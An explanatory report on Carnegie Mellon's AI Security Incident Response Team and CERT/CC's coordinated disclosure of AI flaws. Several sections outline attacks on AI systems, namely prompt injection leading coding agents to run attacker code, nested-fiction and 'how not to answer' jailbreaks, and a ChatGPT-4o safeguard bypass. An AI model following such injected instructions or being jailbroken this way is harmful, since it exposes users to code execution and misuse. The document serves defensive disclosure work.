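# The AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

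## What AISIRT is and why it was set up

The Artificial Intelligence Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) is a group of security and machine learning specialists at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It takes reports of attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them, works out what went wrong, and helps the companies concerned fix the problem. It also researches how to do this work, which had few settled methods when the team started in 2023.

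AISIRT is part of the CERT Division, the cybersecurity arm of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which Carnegie Mellon runs for the US defense department. The division also includes the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an older group that has handled security problems in ordinary software since 1988. Outsiders easily confuse the two groups, which share some work. For example, people report AI flaws to AISIRT through CERT/CC's web form.

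### The institute and the coordination center

The SEI is a federally funded research and development center, which means that a government agency pays for a long-term research organization and a university, nonprofit or company runs it. The agency gets expertise it would struggle to hire directly. In return, the center accepts limits, chiefly that it may not compete with private firms for ordinary contracts. This matters for security work because a software company will more readily describe an unfixed flaw to someone who sells no rival product. However, the SEI's main sponsor is a military department, which may make a foreign company less willing to share.

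The SEI began work in early 1985. According to Carnegie Mellon's spring 2026 advertisement for a new SEI director, the institute has about 553 staff and three technical divisions: AI, CERT and Software Solutions. The SEI already had an AI Division, created in 2021, when it set up AISIRT, but it put the team in CERT, its cybersecurity division. The choice fits the team leaders' view, which they have repeated since the launch, that AI vulnerabilities are a kind of cyber vulnerability.

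CERT/CC was set up in response to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disabled a good part of the early internet in November 1988. Lynch (2017) wrote in an SEI announcement, *Stempfley Named Director of Software Engineering Institute's CERT Division*, that it was the world's first computer security incident response team. An organization calls such a team when someone has attacked its computers. The team establishes what happened, limits the damage, helps restore the systems and warns others who may be attacked next. Many teams also deal with vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker could exploit but may not have exploited yet. An incident, by contrast, has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy.

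The usual procedure for handling vulnerabilities is coordinated disclosure. The person who finds the weakness tells the affected vendors privately, and they get some time to prepare a fix before the public hears of it. Immediate publication would let attackers use the flaw before anyone had a patch, but if the finder never published, users would not know that they needed one and a slow vendor would have little reason to hurry.

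A coordinator such as CERT/CC is useful when many products share one weakness, because a finder who reports it to only one vendor leaves users of the other products exposed. CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026), published that November, describes such a case. Several archive tools and similar programs for Apple computers are designed not to overwrite certain protected files, which they identify by comparing file names byte by byte. Apple's file system, however, can treat two spellings, such as "ß" and "ss", as the same name. An attacker with access to the machine can therefore supply a file under the alternative spelling. The program finds no match on its protected list, but the file system resolves the name to the protected file, and the program overwrites it. Several vendors had this weakness, and they issued patches and assigned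 public identifiers.

### Launch and mandate

SEI researchers became convinced in the summer of 2023 that AI needed its own response team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. AISIRT was partly operational in August and fully operational in October, and the SEI announced it on 28 November. The dates before the announcement come from a talk that Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, and Gregory Touhill, director of the CERT Division, gave at the RSA security conference in May 2024.

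The phrase "world's first" comes from the magazine. McIlvenny and Touhill promised an account of "the first AISIRT" in *Creating an AI Security and Incident Response Team*, the summary of their talk. That is a safer claim, because AISIRT is the SEI's name for its own team. In its launch announcement, the SEI used "world's first" only for CERT/CC. The magazine did not compare AISIRT with the security teams inside AI companies, so how much "world's first" means depends on how narrowly one defines the category.

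In its announcement, the Software Engineering Institute (2023) gave the team two main jobs. The team would analyze and respond to threats and security incidents arising from advances in AI and machine learning, and lead research on incident response and on mitigating vulnerabilities in AI and machine learning systems. It would draw on experts from across the university for both. Its scope ranged from "commerce and lifestyle platforms" to critical infrastructure, in which the SEI included defense and national security. The SEI emphasized critical infrastructure most.

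By the following May, Infosecurity Magazine was describing a narrower focus on AI systems that defense and national security organizations use or take an interest in. Touhill offered a way to reconcile the two descriptions in *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, a Federal News Network interview about the new team. He said that the team was taking reports from government, industry and consumers, and that national security and national prosperity had become hard to separate. That is plausible for software that a ministry and a shopping site might both use, but it doesn't settle whose case comes first when the team is short of people.

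### The reasons given

Paul Nielsen, the SEI's director at the launch, justified the team on national security grounds. He said in the announcement, without citing a specific case, that SEI experts were already working on AI vulnerabilities that adversaries might exploit against national assets "with potentially disastrous consequences". He said this work had reinforced the need for "a coordination center in the AI ecosystem".

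Touhill told Federal News Network that CERT/CC had been receiving numerous reports of attacks on AI systems through their data supply chains, algorithms, hardware and software. He said people were also scanning AI systems to learn which models and frameworks they used. All of these reports were under embargo at the time, as is normal for unfixed flaws, so outsiders could not check them. At the RSA Conference, he and McIlvenny described a continuous increase in attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI. Infosecurity Magazine reported the trend without figures.

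The claim that AI lacked a proper reporting channel has better outside support. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024), which first appeared about ten weeks after the launch, describes the reporting of AI harms as ad hoc, with no structured process for disclosing or addressing algorithmic flaws. It contrasts this with the coordinated disclosure that software security already had.

Touhill justified creating a new team mostly by the scale of AI systems, although CERT/CC already existed and he thought AI and ordinary software had far more in common than not. A large AI system may spread its processing over several clouds run by different vendors. It takes in far more data than a normal business system, and its parts are often written in several programming languages. Because a fault could be in so many places, investigators find it extremely hard to tell an attack from a defect. Touhill added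 that a generative model keeps learning while its data changes, so nobody can return to the exact moment when something went wrong.

That last point is too strong as a general rule, because most deployed language models do not learn between releases. Failures are still hard to reproduce because the model's output is usually partly random, the vendor may replace the model without much notice, and the documents or web pages it reads will change. But an investigator who has the right version and good logs can often come close to reproducing the failure.

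Touhill also said that some of the reported problems were "self-inflicted wounds", because developers racing to market had skipped well-known software engineering practices. This slightly weakens the case for a special team, since the remedy is to follow those practices, but it helps explain why the SEI built AISIRT out of an existing cybersecurity operation.

### Structure and people

McIlvenny and Touhill presented AISIRT as an adaptation of an ordinary computer security incident response team, with four components. Infosecurity Magazine names the components without describing them, but the names are close to standard industry terms.

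The AI incident response element covers events that have already happened. When someone reports that a system is behaving strangely, responders have to decide whether the cause is a design defect, poisoned training data or an active adversary. The AI vulnerability discovery toolset is for finding weaknesses before anyone reports or exploits them. In May 2024 this was partly an ambition, as the speakers conceded that the tools to identify AI vulnerabilities "aren't there yet". The AI vulnerability management framework applies once a weakness is known. In ordinary security practice, this means confirming the report, judging its severity, identifying which products share the problem and tracking the repair until it is complete. The remaining component, an AI situational awareness service, corresponds to other response teams' work of watching for new threats and warning the people they serve.

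McIlvenny estimated that at least 20% of this structure would have to change. She and Touhill also wanted AISIRT to become a hub for best practices, standards and guidelines on AI for defense and national security organizations. They planned a wider community of practice around it, including universities, companies and legislative bodies.

AISIRT's listed roles are mostly those of any response team: system and database administrators, network engineers, and threat intelligence researchers, who study attackers and their methods. AISIRT also includes AI and machine learning practitioners. The team lead must be able to explain technical findings to the people affected, and specialists from Carnegie Mellon or trusted outside partners join when a case requires them. Some of these people may therefore work for AISIRT only part-time, so the team's size is hard to estimate from the list.

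McIlvenny runs AISIRT alongside a larger job as technical director of threat analysis in the CERT Division, where her staff work on AI security, malicious code, vulnerability analysis and threat intelligence. According to the National Association of Corporate Directors' biography, *Lauren McIllvany* (the title misspells her name), she came from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, where she was a senior data scientist and supervisor. There she developed methods for detecting and predicting threats from large bodies of text. Touhill joined the CERT Division in 2021 after retiring from the Air Force as a brigadier general and serving as the federal government's chief information security officer, according to the SEI's *Former Federal CISO Touhill Named New Director*.

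### Sponsors, the 2023 executive order and funding

AISIRT has worked with government from the start, though it is not a government agency. Touhill told Federal News Network that the team was working with the defense and homeland security departments through its sponsors there. It had also briefed the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks. He said the CERT Division shared information with more than 3,900 companies. When asked whether the team's output would be public, he talked about the SEI's work with standards bodies but did not give a definite answer.

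At the launch, the SEI also said AISIRT would help develop the "security response capabilities" that President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI had asked for. It did not say which provisions it meant. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The revocation seems to have made little difference to the team's task. AISIRT was already at work in August 2023, before the order was issued, so the order can at most have added to an existing mandate. In June 2025, five months after the revocation, the defense department renewed Carnegie Mellon's contract to run the SEI for another five years. Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission* reported the renewal and described AISIRT's purpose as identifying, analyzing and responding to threats, vulnerabilities and incidents that emerge from advances in AI and machine learning. This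 wording is nearly the same as in 2023, but adds vulnerabilities. The team was still active under McIlvenny in July 2026, when Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* reported that AISIRT and CERT/CC experts would together review reports from a new AI flaw-reporting website and arrange disclosure where warranted. These are one-line descriptions in university news articles, and a formal tasking from the sponsors could be more specific or could have changed without the articles showing it.

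The available funding and staffing figures cover the SEI as a whole. Carnegie Mellon's *Paul Nielsen to Conclude Over Two Decades of Guiding the SEI's Growth*, which announced his departure in February 2026, said that the institute's annual funding had more than tripled under him. It put total funding over his tenure of more than two decades at nearly $3 billion, an average of less than $150 million a year. Neither the launch announcement nor these later articles give a budget or headcount for AISIRT, so they don't show whether the team is a handful of people or several dozen.

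Nielsen agreed to stay until the university found a successor. On 2 November 2026 it named Jason M. Brown as the next director and chief executive, according to the Software Engineering Institute's *Carnegie Mellon University Names Jason Brown Next Director and CEO* (2026).

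## What counts as an AI vulnerability

Before AISIRT can act on a report, someone has to decide whether it describes a vulnerability. The answer is usually clear for ordinary software, but an AI model can misbehave badly even when its code has no bug and nobody has attacked it.

McIlvenny gave the team's working definition of an AI vulnerability in the May 2024 talk at the RSA conference. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the definition includes traditional software vulnerabilities, adversarial machine learning weaknesses, and flaws that lead to joint cyber-AI attacks. The description of the Software Engineering Institute's September 2024 podcast with McIlvenny, *Best Practices and Lessons Learned in Standing Up an AISIRT*, divides attacks in the same way.

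### The three categories

Traditional vulnerabilities are programming mistakes in the software and hardware that surround a model. McIlvenny and Touhill mentioned GPU kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations on graphics chips. Regardless of what the model has learned, a badly written kernel can leak the contents of memory, where an attacker may find sensitive information.

In adversarial machine learning, by contrast, the attacker exploits what the model has learned. In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber found that adding certain text to a malicious file could get it past Cylance's antivirus product, which used a model to tell malicious files from harmless ones. CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, but *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that the weakness never received an identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures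 (CVE), the standard public catalogue. Yet a weakness in Proofpoint's email filter, which let outsiders build a copy of the model from its scores, did receive one. People therefore disagreed about what counts as an AI vulnerability well before AISIRT existed.

A joint attack uses the model as a way into the computer system around it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) cites a flaw of this kind, which Cursor patched in its AI coding tool. The attack began with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads and the model follows them. Cursor's agent could then run whatever code the attacker chose. Prompt injection depends on how language models treat text, but letting an attacker run code is one of the oldest problems in computer security.

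Other researchers divide the field differently. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) sorted CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI, AI supply chain and adversarial AI groups, with no separate group for combined attacks.

### The team's thesis and its first lessons

McIlvenny and Touhill presented eight lessons from AISIRT's first months, beginning with "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities". Security Management's *Meeting the AI Moment* (2024) quotes McIlvenny adding that "it's nothing brand new" and reports her view that many cybersecurity processes still work for AI.

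According to the other lessons, AI still needs some special treatment. The speakers said that cybersecurity processes were mature but should keep evolving to support AI, and that AI systems differed from traditional IT "in several interesting ways". They had found vulnerabilities throughout the system, and its complexity made it harder to sort reports, diagnose faults and fix them. The thesis is therefore that an exploitable weakness in an AI system belongs in the existing procedure, even if several of its steps need new methods.

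Two more lessons about prevention were that AI developers needed training in secure development tailored to their work, and that organizations should have specialists attack their systems throughout development, when serious weaknesses are cheaper to fix. This advice is sensible, but neither account of the talk gives the number or type of cases it is based on.

The remaining lesson, that discovery tools are immature, affects how the team learns of vulnerabilities. Security Management describes passive discovery, in which outsiders report a problem, and targeted discovery, in which the team uses intelligence about threats to particular missions to decide where to look. Without good tools, a team will presumably depend more on outsiders' reports.

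In *CVD for AI/ML*, Allen Householder, a CERT/CC researcher posting as ahouseholder (2024), linked to a white paper on the lessons of coordinated disclosure for AI and suggested adding its content to the project's website. *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*, a separate CERT/CC online guide, grew out of a 2014–2015 study of internet-connected devices and now also covers AI. It explains in more detail why diagnosis is hard. Analysts can often see a model's inputs and outputs but not what happens in between, which even the developers may not understand. Many systems sit behind an interface on someone else's servers. They run on specialized chips that most vulnerability analysts don't know well, and the usual tools for inspecting software work poorly there.

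The guide also criticizes developers, many of whom build AI systems on "naive" assumptions about how hostile the outside world will be. They also include other people's models that they can't properly inspect, and an application that depends on a particular outside model may be hard to update. New vendors are often surprised that strangers report vulnerabilities to them, and CERT/CC ends up repeating decades-old arguments about disclosure. When CERT/CC talked with AI developers, it wasn't always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean.

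That last difficulty is the most serious for the thesis. If a problem can't be fixed, or fixing it means retraining a model with uncertain results, it is hard to say how long a vendor should get before it is made public.

### The argument for a separate category

Some researchers think the existing system leaves out too much. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe a "growing disconnect" between established disclosure and AI security. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, whose paper is a later version of *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, go further and propose a separate process. Their argument has roughly these premises:

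1. The CVE program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. In other words, the attacker reads secrets, tampers with something or stops it from working.
2. Many serious model failures, such as bias against a group of people, don't fit that definition.
3. Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so a single bad output may prove nothing. A report often needs statistical evidence.
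4. Whether a given behavior is a failure depends on what the developer built the model to do, and CVE has no defined scope for each system.

They conclude that AI needs the broader concept of a "flaw", which they define as unexpected model behavior outside the "defined intent and scope" of the design.

They illustrate the third premise with a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is almost useless, and even thousands of missed emails may only give the vendor more training data. A simple method that gets past the filter every time is valuable. The example supports their point about evidence, but it also helps the SEI's case, because such a method is an exploit in the ordinary sense.

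For the fourth premise, they compare Meta's Llama 2 with a base language model that Mistral released for other developers to adapt. Meta published a detailed model card, a document that describes a model's purpose and limits, while Mistral's card was much sparser. The same output could therefore count as a flaw in one model and not in the other.

In the process Cattell and colleagues propose, the reporter submits sample inputs and outputs and explains how they contradict the model card. The vendor checks that the samples support the claim, then decides whether the behavior is within scope and violates the stated intent. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the vendor won't show the reporter. In ordinary disclosure, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can publish a notice even if the vendor disagrees, so Cattell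 and colleagues overstate the case when they say a rejected reporter can only go public.

The weak point is the model card, because the vendor writes it. A company could avoid most reports by promising very little, and the paper's own examples of acceptable scope statements include a language model "with no protections", for which prompt injection doesn't count. The paper partly addresses this with a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once it is widespread enough, even if the card never mentioned it, but the paper doesn't set the threshold. The AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, a page by a co-author of the paper, acknowledges that the process was untested and describes a partial trial at the second Generative Red Team, a public event at the 2024 DEF CON hacker convention.

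### The reply from outcomes

Piao and colleagues describe an opposing view, in which whether a failure violates a security property matters more than how it happens. If a command leaks sensitive data, it doesn't matter whether the attacker exploited a database or a language model. This view is close to McIlvenny's and explains why old procedures can handle new attacks.

Machine learning attacks in the research literature tend to ignore practical obstacles, such as getting access to the system or coping with changing light. *Securing AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, therefore recommends that people disclosing these weaknesses make more effort to supply working exploits. That would make AI reports more like ordinary vulnerability reports.

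But the reply answers only part of the argument. It shows that a data leak is a security problem even when its cause is unusual. A biased hiring model may leak no data, in which case there is no security outcome.

CERT/CC has also long used a broader definition than the CVE program. The Software Engineering Institute's slides *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) define a vulnerability as something that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. A paper of the same title by Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) explored how vulnerability management would change if machine learning flaws received CVE IDs. AISIRT seems to have kept the policy test, since Security Management reports that the team's incident analysis includes checking whether an attack violated existing security policies.

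Under this definition, much of the dispute is about which policies are *security* policies. A rule that customers can't read each other's files obviously is one. A rule that a chatbot must not explain how to make a weapon is less obviously one, and a promise to treat job applicants fairly doesn't seem like one.

### Three cases

**Unsafe file loading.** NumPy, a Python library used throughout machine learning, has a CVE entry for unsafe loading of saved data. The format can contain instructions as well as numbers, so a user who opens a malicious file may run an attacker's code. Cattell and colleagues class this as an "infrastructure" report and do not object to giving it a CVE ID. It also fits the first of AISIRT's categories. Ordinary disclosure works well here because developers can make safe loading the default and warn users about the unsafe option, even if loading Python objects is an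 intended use of the function.

A **jailbreak** is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two that worked on several companies' chatbots. In one, the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario, then sets a second one inside it where the safeguards supposedly don't apply. In the other, the user asks how the model should *not* answer, then moves back and forth between normal and forbidden questions.

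DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, replied that the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example it had received were hallucinations, so the model had leaked no real information. It called the attack a traditional jailbreak "rather than an architectural-level vulnerability". The notice lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak and "Unknown" for the second.

DeepSeek was right that invented secrets are not a breach of confidentiality. But CERT/CC was mainly concerned that the jailbreaks could get chatbots to help with drugs, weapons, phishing and malicious code. DeepSeek did not deny that its safeguards had failed, and described a jailbreak as "bypassing security restrictions". "Not Affected" only makes sense if a jailbreak isn't a vulnerability, which was the point in dispute. If "architectural" refers to where the fault lies in the system, the distinction is also about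 mechanism, which matters little on the outcome view.

CERT/CC rated the individual jailbreaks as low severity. It was more worried that nearly the same wording worked on so many models, which it took as a sign of a systemic weakness. That is a good reason to coordinate a response, whether or not the problem is called a vulnerability.

The CVE definition doesn't settle whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability, because the effect depends on what the model can reach. A chatbot that gives a forbidden answer to the person who asked for it exposes nobody's data, but an assistant with access to other people's email might. Cattell and colleagues would check the model card, so a product that promises to refuse weapons instructions has a flaw if a jailbreak defeats the refusal. I find this test clearer, though it depends on what the vendor has promised.

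Suppose a company says its image generator shows people in each profession at US demographic rates, one of the sample promises in Cattell and colleagues' paper. One picture of a male surgeon wouldn't show that the generator's output is biased, but several hundred images might, unless the reporter chose the prompts or pictures selectively. The vendor could reject the report for that selectivity, and the panel could ask for the vendor's own data before ruling on an appeal.

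The CVE definition is of little use here, because nobody has exploited anything. That would change if an attacker had poisoned the training data to create the bias, since tampering with a model damages its integrity. The images could be identical in both cases, so whether something is a vulnerability depends partly on its cause. Cattell and colleagues are right about this case. Ordinary bias doesn't clearly fit any of AISIRT's three categories, although the team now also reviews submissions from FLARE-AI, a website that accepts reports of every kind of flaw.

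### What vendors accept

Piao and colleagues looked at how companies draw the line in practice. They took 264 AI vendors from product lists by the market research firm Gartner, searched for their disclosure policies, and found 168 policy documents. The other 96 vendors, or 36%, had no public channel for reports. Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI vulnerabilities explicitly. The researchers then counted how often those policies included or excluded particular problems:

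| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unauthorized data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization failures | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accept AI problems that have a familiar security outcome, which is roughly consistent with the SEI's thesis. Similarly, 20 of the 33 bug bounty programs with public prices for AI vulnerabilities paid for them on the same scale as for other vulnerabilities.

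Vendors gave more varied reasons for exclusion. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the behavior was expected. Others said that the risk was low, or that they couldn't patch such problems or reproduce them consistently. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. But Anthropic expanded its bounty program to cover attacks on its safeguards.

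These policies are not neutral evidence of what counts as a vulnerability. A vendor has good reason to want reports of model extraction, which threatens its property, and less reason to pay for reports of every harmful answer. The numbers are also small, with only 11 policies mentioning jailbreaks. A vendor may also accept reports of problems that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor fixed the prompt injection flaw even though its policy didn't mention AI vulnerabilities.

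Still, the gap is large for harms other than security breaches. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which probably inflates the 41% figure, but most people who find a biased or abusive output will still have trouble getting a vendor to treat it as a vulnerability.

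## How a report is handled, from intake to public notice

AISIRT receives reports through CERT/CC's web form, and CERT/CC issues the public notices, called vulnerability notes, under its own name. Outsiders therefore learn how AI reports are handled mainly from CERT/CC's published rules and notes.

### Intake and triage

CERT/CC analysts first check whether a report seems correct, then decide whether to take the case. They turn down some valid reports because the problem is minor or they lack the time. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, they also consider how much a coordinator could help. Whatever they decide, they advise the reporter to try contacting the vendor directly.

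A reporter who submits the form accepts that CERT/CC makes the final decisions about how it coordinates the case and what it publishes on its own site. The reporter still owns the information and may publish it at any time, even if CERT/CC wants to wait.

Most of the work then takes place in VINCE, an online platform where the reporter, the vendors and CERT/CC discuss the case privately. Reporters need an account to talk to the vendors there or follow the case, and vendors need one to see the report. CERT/CC tells both to expect a reply from its staff within three days.

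Some reports are easy to reproduce. In late 2024 a researcher, Dave Kuszmar, reported a jailbreak that bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes how staff reproduced it several times in a row, which made the report much harder to dismiss as a fluke. ChatGPT removed their prompt for violating its usage policies but still answered it, which suggests that one safeguard caught the problem while another let the answer through.

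A flaw in graphics chips (GPUs) took more preparation. The security firm Trail of Bits found that on some GPUs one program could read data that another had left in memory, and it used the flaw to reconstruct a chatbot's replies to another user of the same machine. Its *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes tests of 11 devices from seven vendors using two short programs, one that wrote known values into memory and one that looked for them. A vendor could run the same test. Trail of Bits sent its report on 8 September 2023, and CERT/CC began contacting vendors three days later.

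### Finding and notifying the vendors

When CERT/CC notifies a vendor, it asks whether the vulnerability is real, whether a recent or upcoming release deals with it, and if not, when a fix might arrive. It also invites a written statement, which it will print word for word, even after publication.

CERT/CC's policy allows it to share details of a report before the public notice with outside experts, operators of critical infrastructure, vendors whose products turn out to be safe, and its own sponsors. The sponsors include CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its access may make foreign companies even warier. CERT/CC shares details only with people it trusts who can help with the solution, or with infrastructure sites it thinks are at risk.

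The GPU case shows how wide notification can help. CERT/CC contacted all the major GPU makers, and the group later grew to include software companies such as Google and Microsoft, and Khronos, which develops several GPU programming standards. Trail of Bits had found no leak on the one Imagination GPU it tested, but Google found one on other Imagination models. By then, Imagination had released a fix. Arm's chips had returned some suspicious data, which Arm's engineers traced to a program reusing its own memory. One researcher working with one vendor would probably have missed the Imagination flaw and might have wrongly accused Arm.

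But notifying many vendors doesn't guarantee that they will engage. Apple didn't reply until 13 January 2024, three days before publication, despite several attempts to reach it through CERT/CC. Microsoft concluded that the behavior was by design and closed its case. CERT/CC published Microsoft's reply and listed its products as not affected.

CERT/CC was less orderly in handling the two jailbreaks that worked on many companies' chatbots, a case where a coordinator was supposed to be valuable because it would look across the whole market. It notified five vendors on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, which gave the first five 50 days' notice and X 17. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot as an affected product, but Microsoft is not in its table of notified vendors. CERT/CC may have reached Microsoft some other way, but nothing in the note indicates this.

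The least productive case concerned companies that sell AI voice agents, which can make and answer phone calls. *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* (Kriplani, 2025), a note for CERT/CC, reported that Retell AI's product had too few safeguards to stop customers from using it for large-scale phone scams. CERT/CC notified Retell in late August 2025 and four similar companies in late September. None of the five gave a statement. The note describes only Retell's product and lists the other companies' status as "Unknown", so readers can't tell whether those companies' products share the problem or CERT/CC merely asked them about it.

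### The waiting period

CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. It adopted this rule in October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000), and its current policy begins with the same wording. CERT/CC argues that 45 days is already demanding for a large organization and that a shorter deadline wouldn't produce fixes sooner. It also says that if it never published unfixed flaws, researchers would feel they had to go public themselves to pressure vendors.

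CERT/CC's documents differ slightly on when the 45-day disclosure period starts. Under the policy, it starts with the initial report, but under the guides for reporters and vendors, it starts when CERT/CC first tries to contact the vendor. CERT/CC published the ChatGPT-4o note exactly 45 days after notifying OpenAI, which fits the guides.

CERT/CC publishes before the deadline if attackers are already using the flaw, and allows more time if the fix requires changing a standard or a core part of an operating system. It may also negotiate another date.

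Two cases show how the rule works for flaws in AI code. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) concerns an open-source AI agent framework from ModelScope, a Chinese model-sharing platform. A prompt injection could make the agent run an attacker's commands on the user's computer. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) concerns one of the most widely used libraries for running AI models. The library saved code from a model's online repository before asking whether the user trusted that code.

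| Case | First notice to a vendor | Published | Days | Vendor statements listed |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| GPU memory leak | 11 September 2023 | 16 January 2024 | 127 | 5 from 12 vendors |
| ChatGPT-4o jailbreak | 16 December 2024 | 30 January 2025 | 45 | 0 from 1 |
| Two jailbreaks, several chatbots | 6 March 2025 | 25 April 2025 | 50 | 1 from 7 |
| Voice agents | 29 August 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 87 | 0 from 5 |
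| MS-Agent | 15 January 2026 | 2 March 2026 | 46 | 0 from 1 |
| Transformers | 4 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 28 | 0 from 1, then 1 after a revision |

(The first date in the GPU row is when CERT/CC began its outreach.)

In the GPU case, CERT/CC first proposed 11 December 2023 as the publication date, which already allowed twice the usual time. In November vendors asked for longer, and Trail of Bits agreed to hold its findings until 16 January. The delay was reasonable because the flaw was in hardware and drivers from several companies. Even so, AMD had no fix ready by that date, and Qualcomm had patched only some devices.

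The voice-agent delay is harder to justify from the record. CERT/CC gave four of the companies about two months from its later notices, but doesn't explain in the note why it waited past the usual 45 days for vendors that weren't answering. The 28 days in the Transformers case are also unexplained, though the policy's way of counting would account for them if the researcher reported the flaw in mid-July.

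### The identifier and the public notice

Before publication, CERT/CC or the vendor assigns a CVE ID to an eligible vulnerability. CERT/CC prefers that vendors authorized to issue IDs for their own products do so. It assigns the ID itself when no vendor can or will, or when several vendors are involved and nobody is sure who should. It also shares a draft of the note with the vendor and reporter, usually one or two weeks before publication. In the Transformers case, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026) shows that CERT/CC reserved the ID on 25 August, a week before the note appeared.

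All three notes about flaws in code or hardware have CVE IDs, but the two jailbreak notes and the voice-agent note have none. CERT/CC calls all six problems vulnerabilities, so it seems to use a broader definition than the CVE catalogue's when it decides what to publish. The CVE definition still affects who learns about a problem, because many organizations automatically check their software against CVE records, which the US government's National Vulnerability Database republishes. Those checks won't find a jailbreak that appears only in a CERT/CC note.

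In each note, CERT/CC describes the flaw, its possible impact and what users can do, credits the reporter, and adds a table with the date it notified each vendor, the vendor's status and any statement from the vendor. The most common status in the jailbreak and voice-agent notes is "Unknown", which doesn't mean that a product is safe.

The table can also contradict the text above it. In the ChatGPT-4o note, CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the problem and quoted a company spokesperson, but the table lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and includes no statement. In the note on the two jailbreaks, CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and "altered services to prevent the jailbreak", but the table includes a statement from only one of the seven vendors, DeepSeek, which promised further improvements without describing any change already made.

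Most likely, some vendors replied by email or through a press office, and nobody copied their replies into the table. That would fit the OpenAI case. Readers of the second note still can't tell which companies changed their services, the first thing a customer would want to know.

### Later revisions

CERT/CC can revise a note after publication, as it did with its note on the Transformers library. On 1 September 2026, it reported that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 were affected and that no patch was available. Hugging Face released a fix in version 5.17.0 eight days later. On 24 September, CERT/CC added the fix and a long statement from the company to the note, and changed the affected range to versions 4.57.0 to 5.16.1.

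The original range of affected versions was wrong at both ends. It included some older versions that asked for consent at the right time, which at worst caused needless work. More seriously, it left out the releases after 5.8.1, so for up to three weeks people running recent versions could have concluded they were safe. A reply from Hugging Face during the four weeks before publication would probably have prevented this.

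Hugging Face also disputed the severity. CISA had added a score of 7.8 out of 10 to the CVE record, assuming that an attacker could take complete control of data and systems. Hugging Face scored the flaw at 4.3 because the library still required consent before *running* the downloaded code. That seems right, as CERT/CC itself wrote that the consent check still worked when code was executed.

CERT/CC and Hugging Face also disagreed about whether the saved code could run later, when the user loaded a different model that they trusted. CERT/CC thought it might if the library reused the same storage location. Hugging Face replied that each location's name includes a long identifier for the exact version of the source repository, so two online repositories couldn't share a location. It offered to review any demonstration the reporter had. CERT/CC kept its warning in the note and published the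 objection beside it, as it promises to do in its policy. Hugging Face's argument is specific enough to test, and I would want to see a demonstration before relying on the warning.

CERT/CC sometimes withdraws a finding. Its list for August and September 2026 includes a retraction of a note about a home router. The ChatGPT-4o note had not changed by the end of October 2025, nine months after publication, according to CERT/CC's list for that period, though OpenAI could have altered the service many times in those months.

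### What a fix means

The Transformers fix has a version number and a release date, and anyone can read the public code to confirm that the consent check now comes before the download.

The MS-Agent case shows that open code is useful even when the vendor is silent. ModelScope had supplied no patch or statement by the time the notice was published, but CERT/CC could still explain that the framework tried to block dangerous commands with a list of forbidden patterns, which attackers can often evade. CERT/CC advised developers to permit only approved commands and to isolate the agent from the rest of the computer, changes a competent user could make without ModelScope's help.

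Hardware fixes are harder to distribute, but people can still test them. Six days before publication, Trail of Bits reran its programs on Apple devices and found that an iPad Air no longer leaked, while a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still did. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* later described the company's remedy, an operating mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears some of its memory between them. This mode presumably reduces speed, but customers know what it does.

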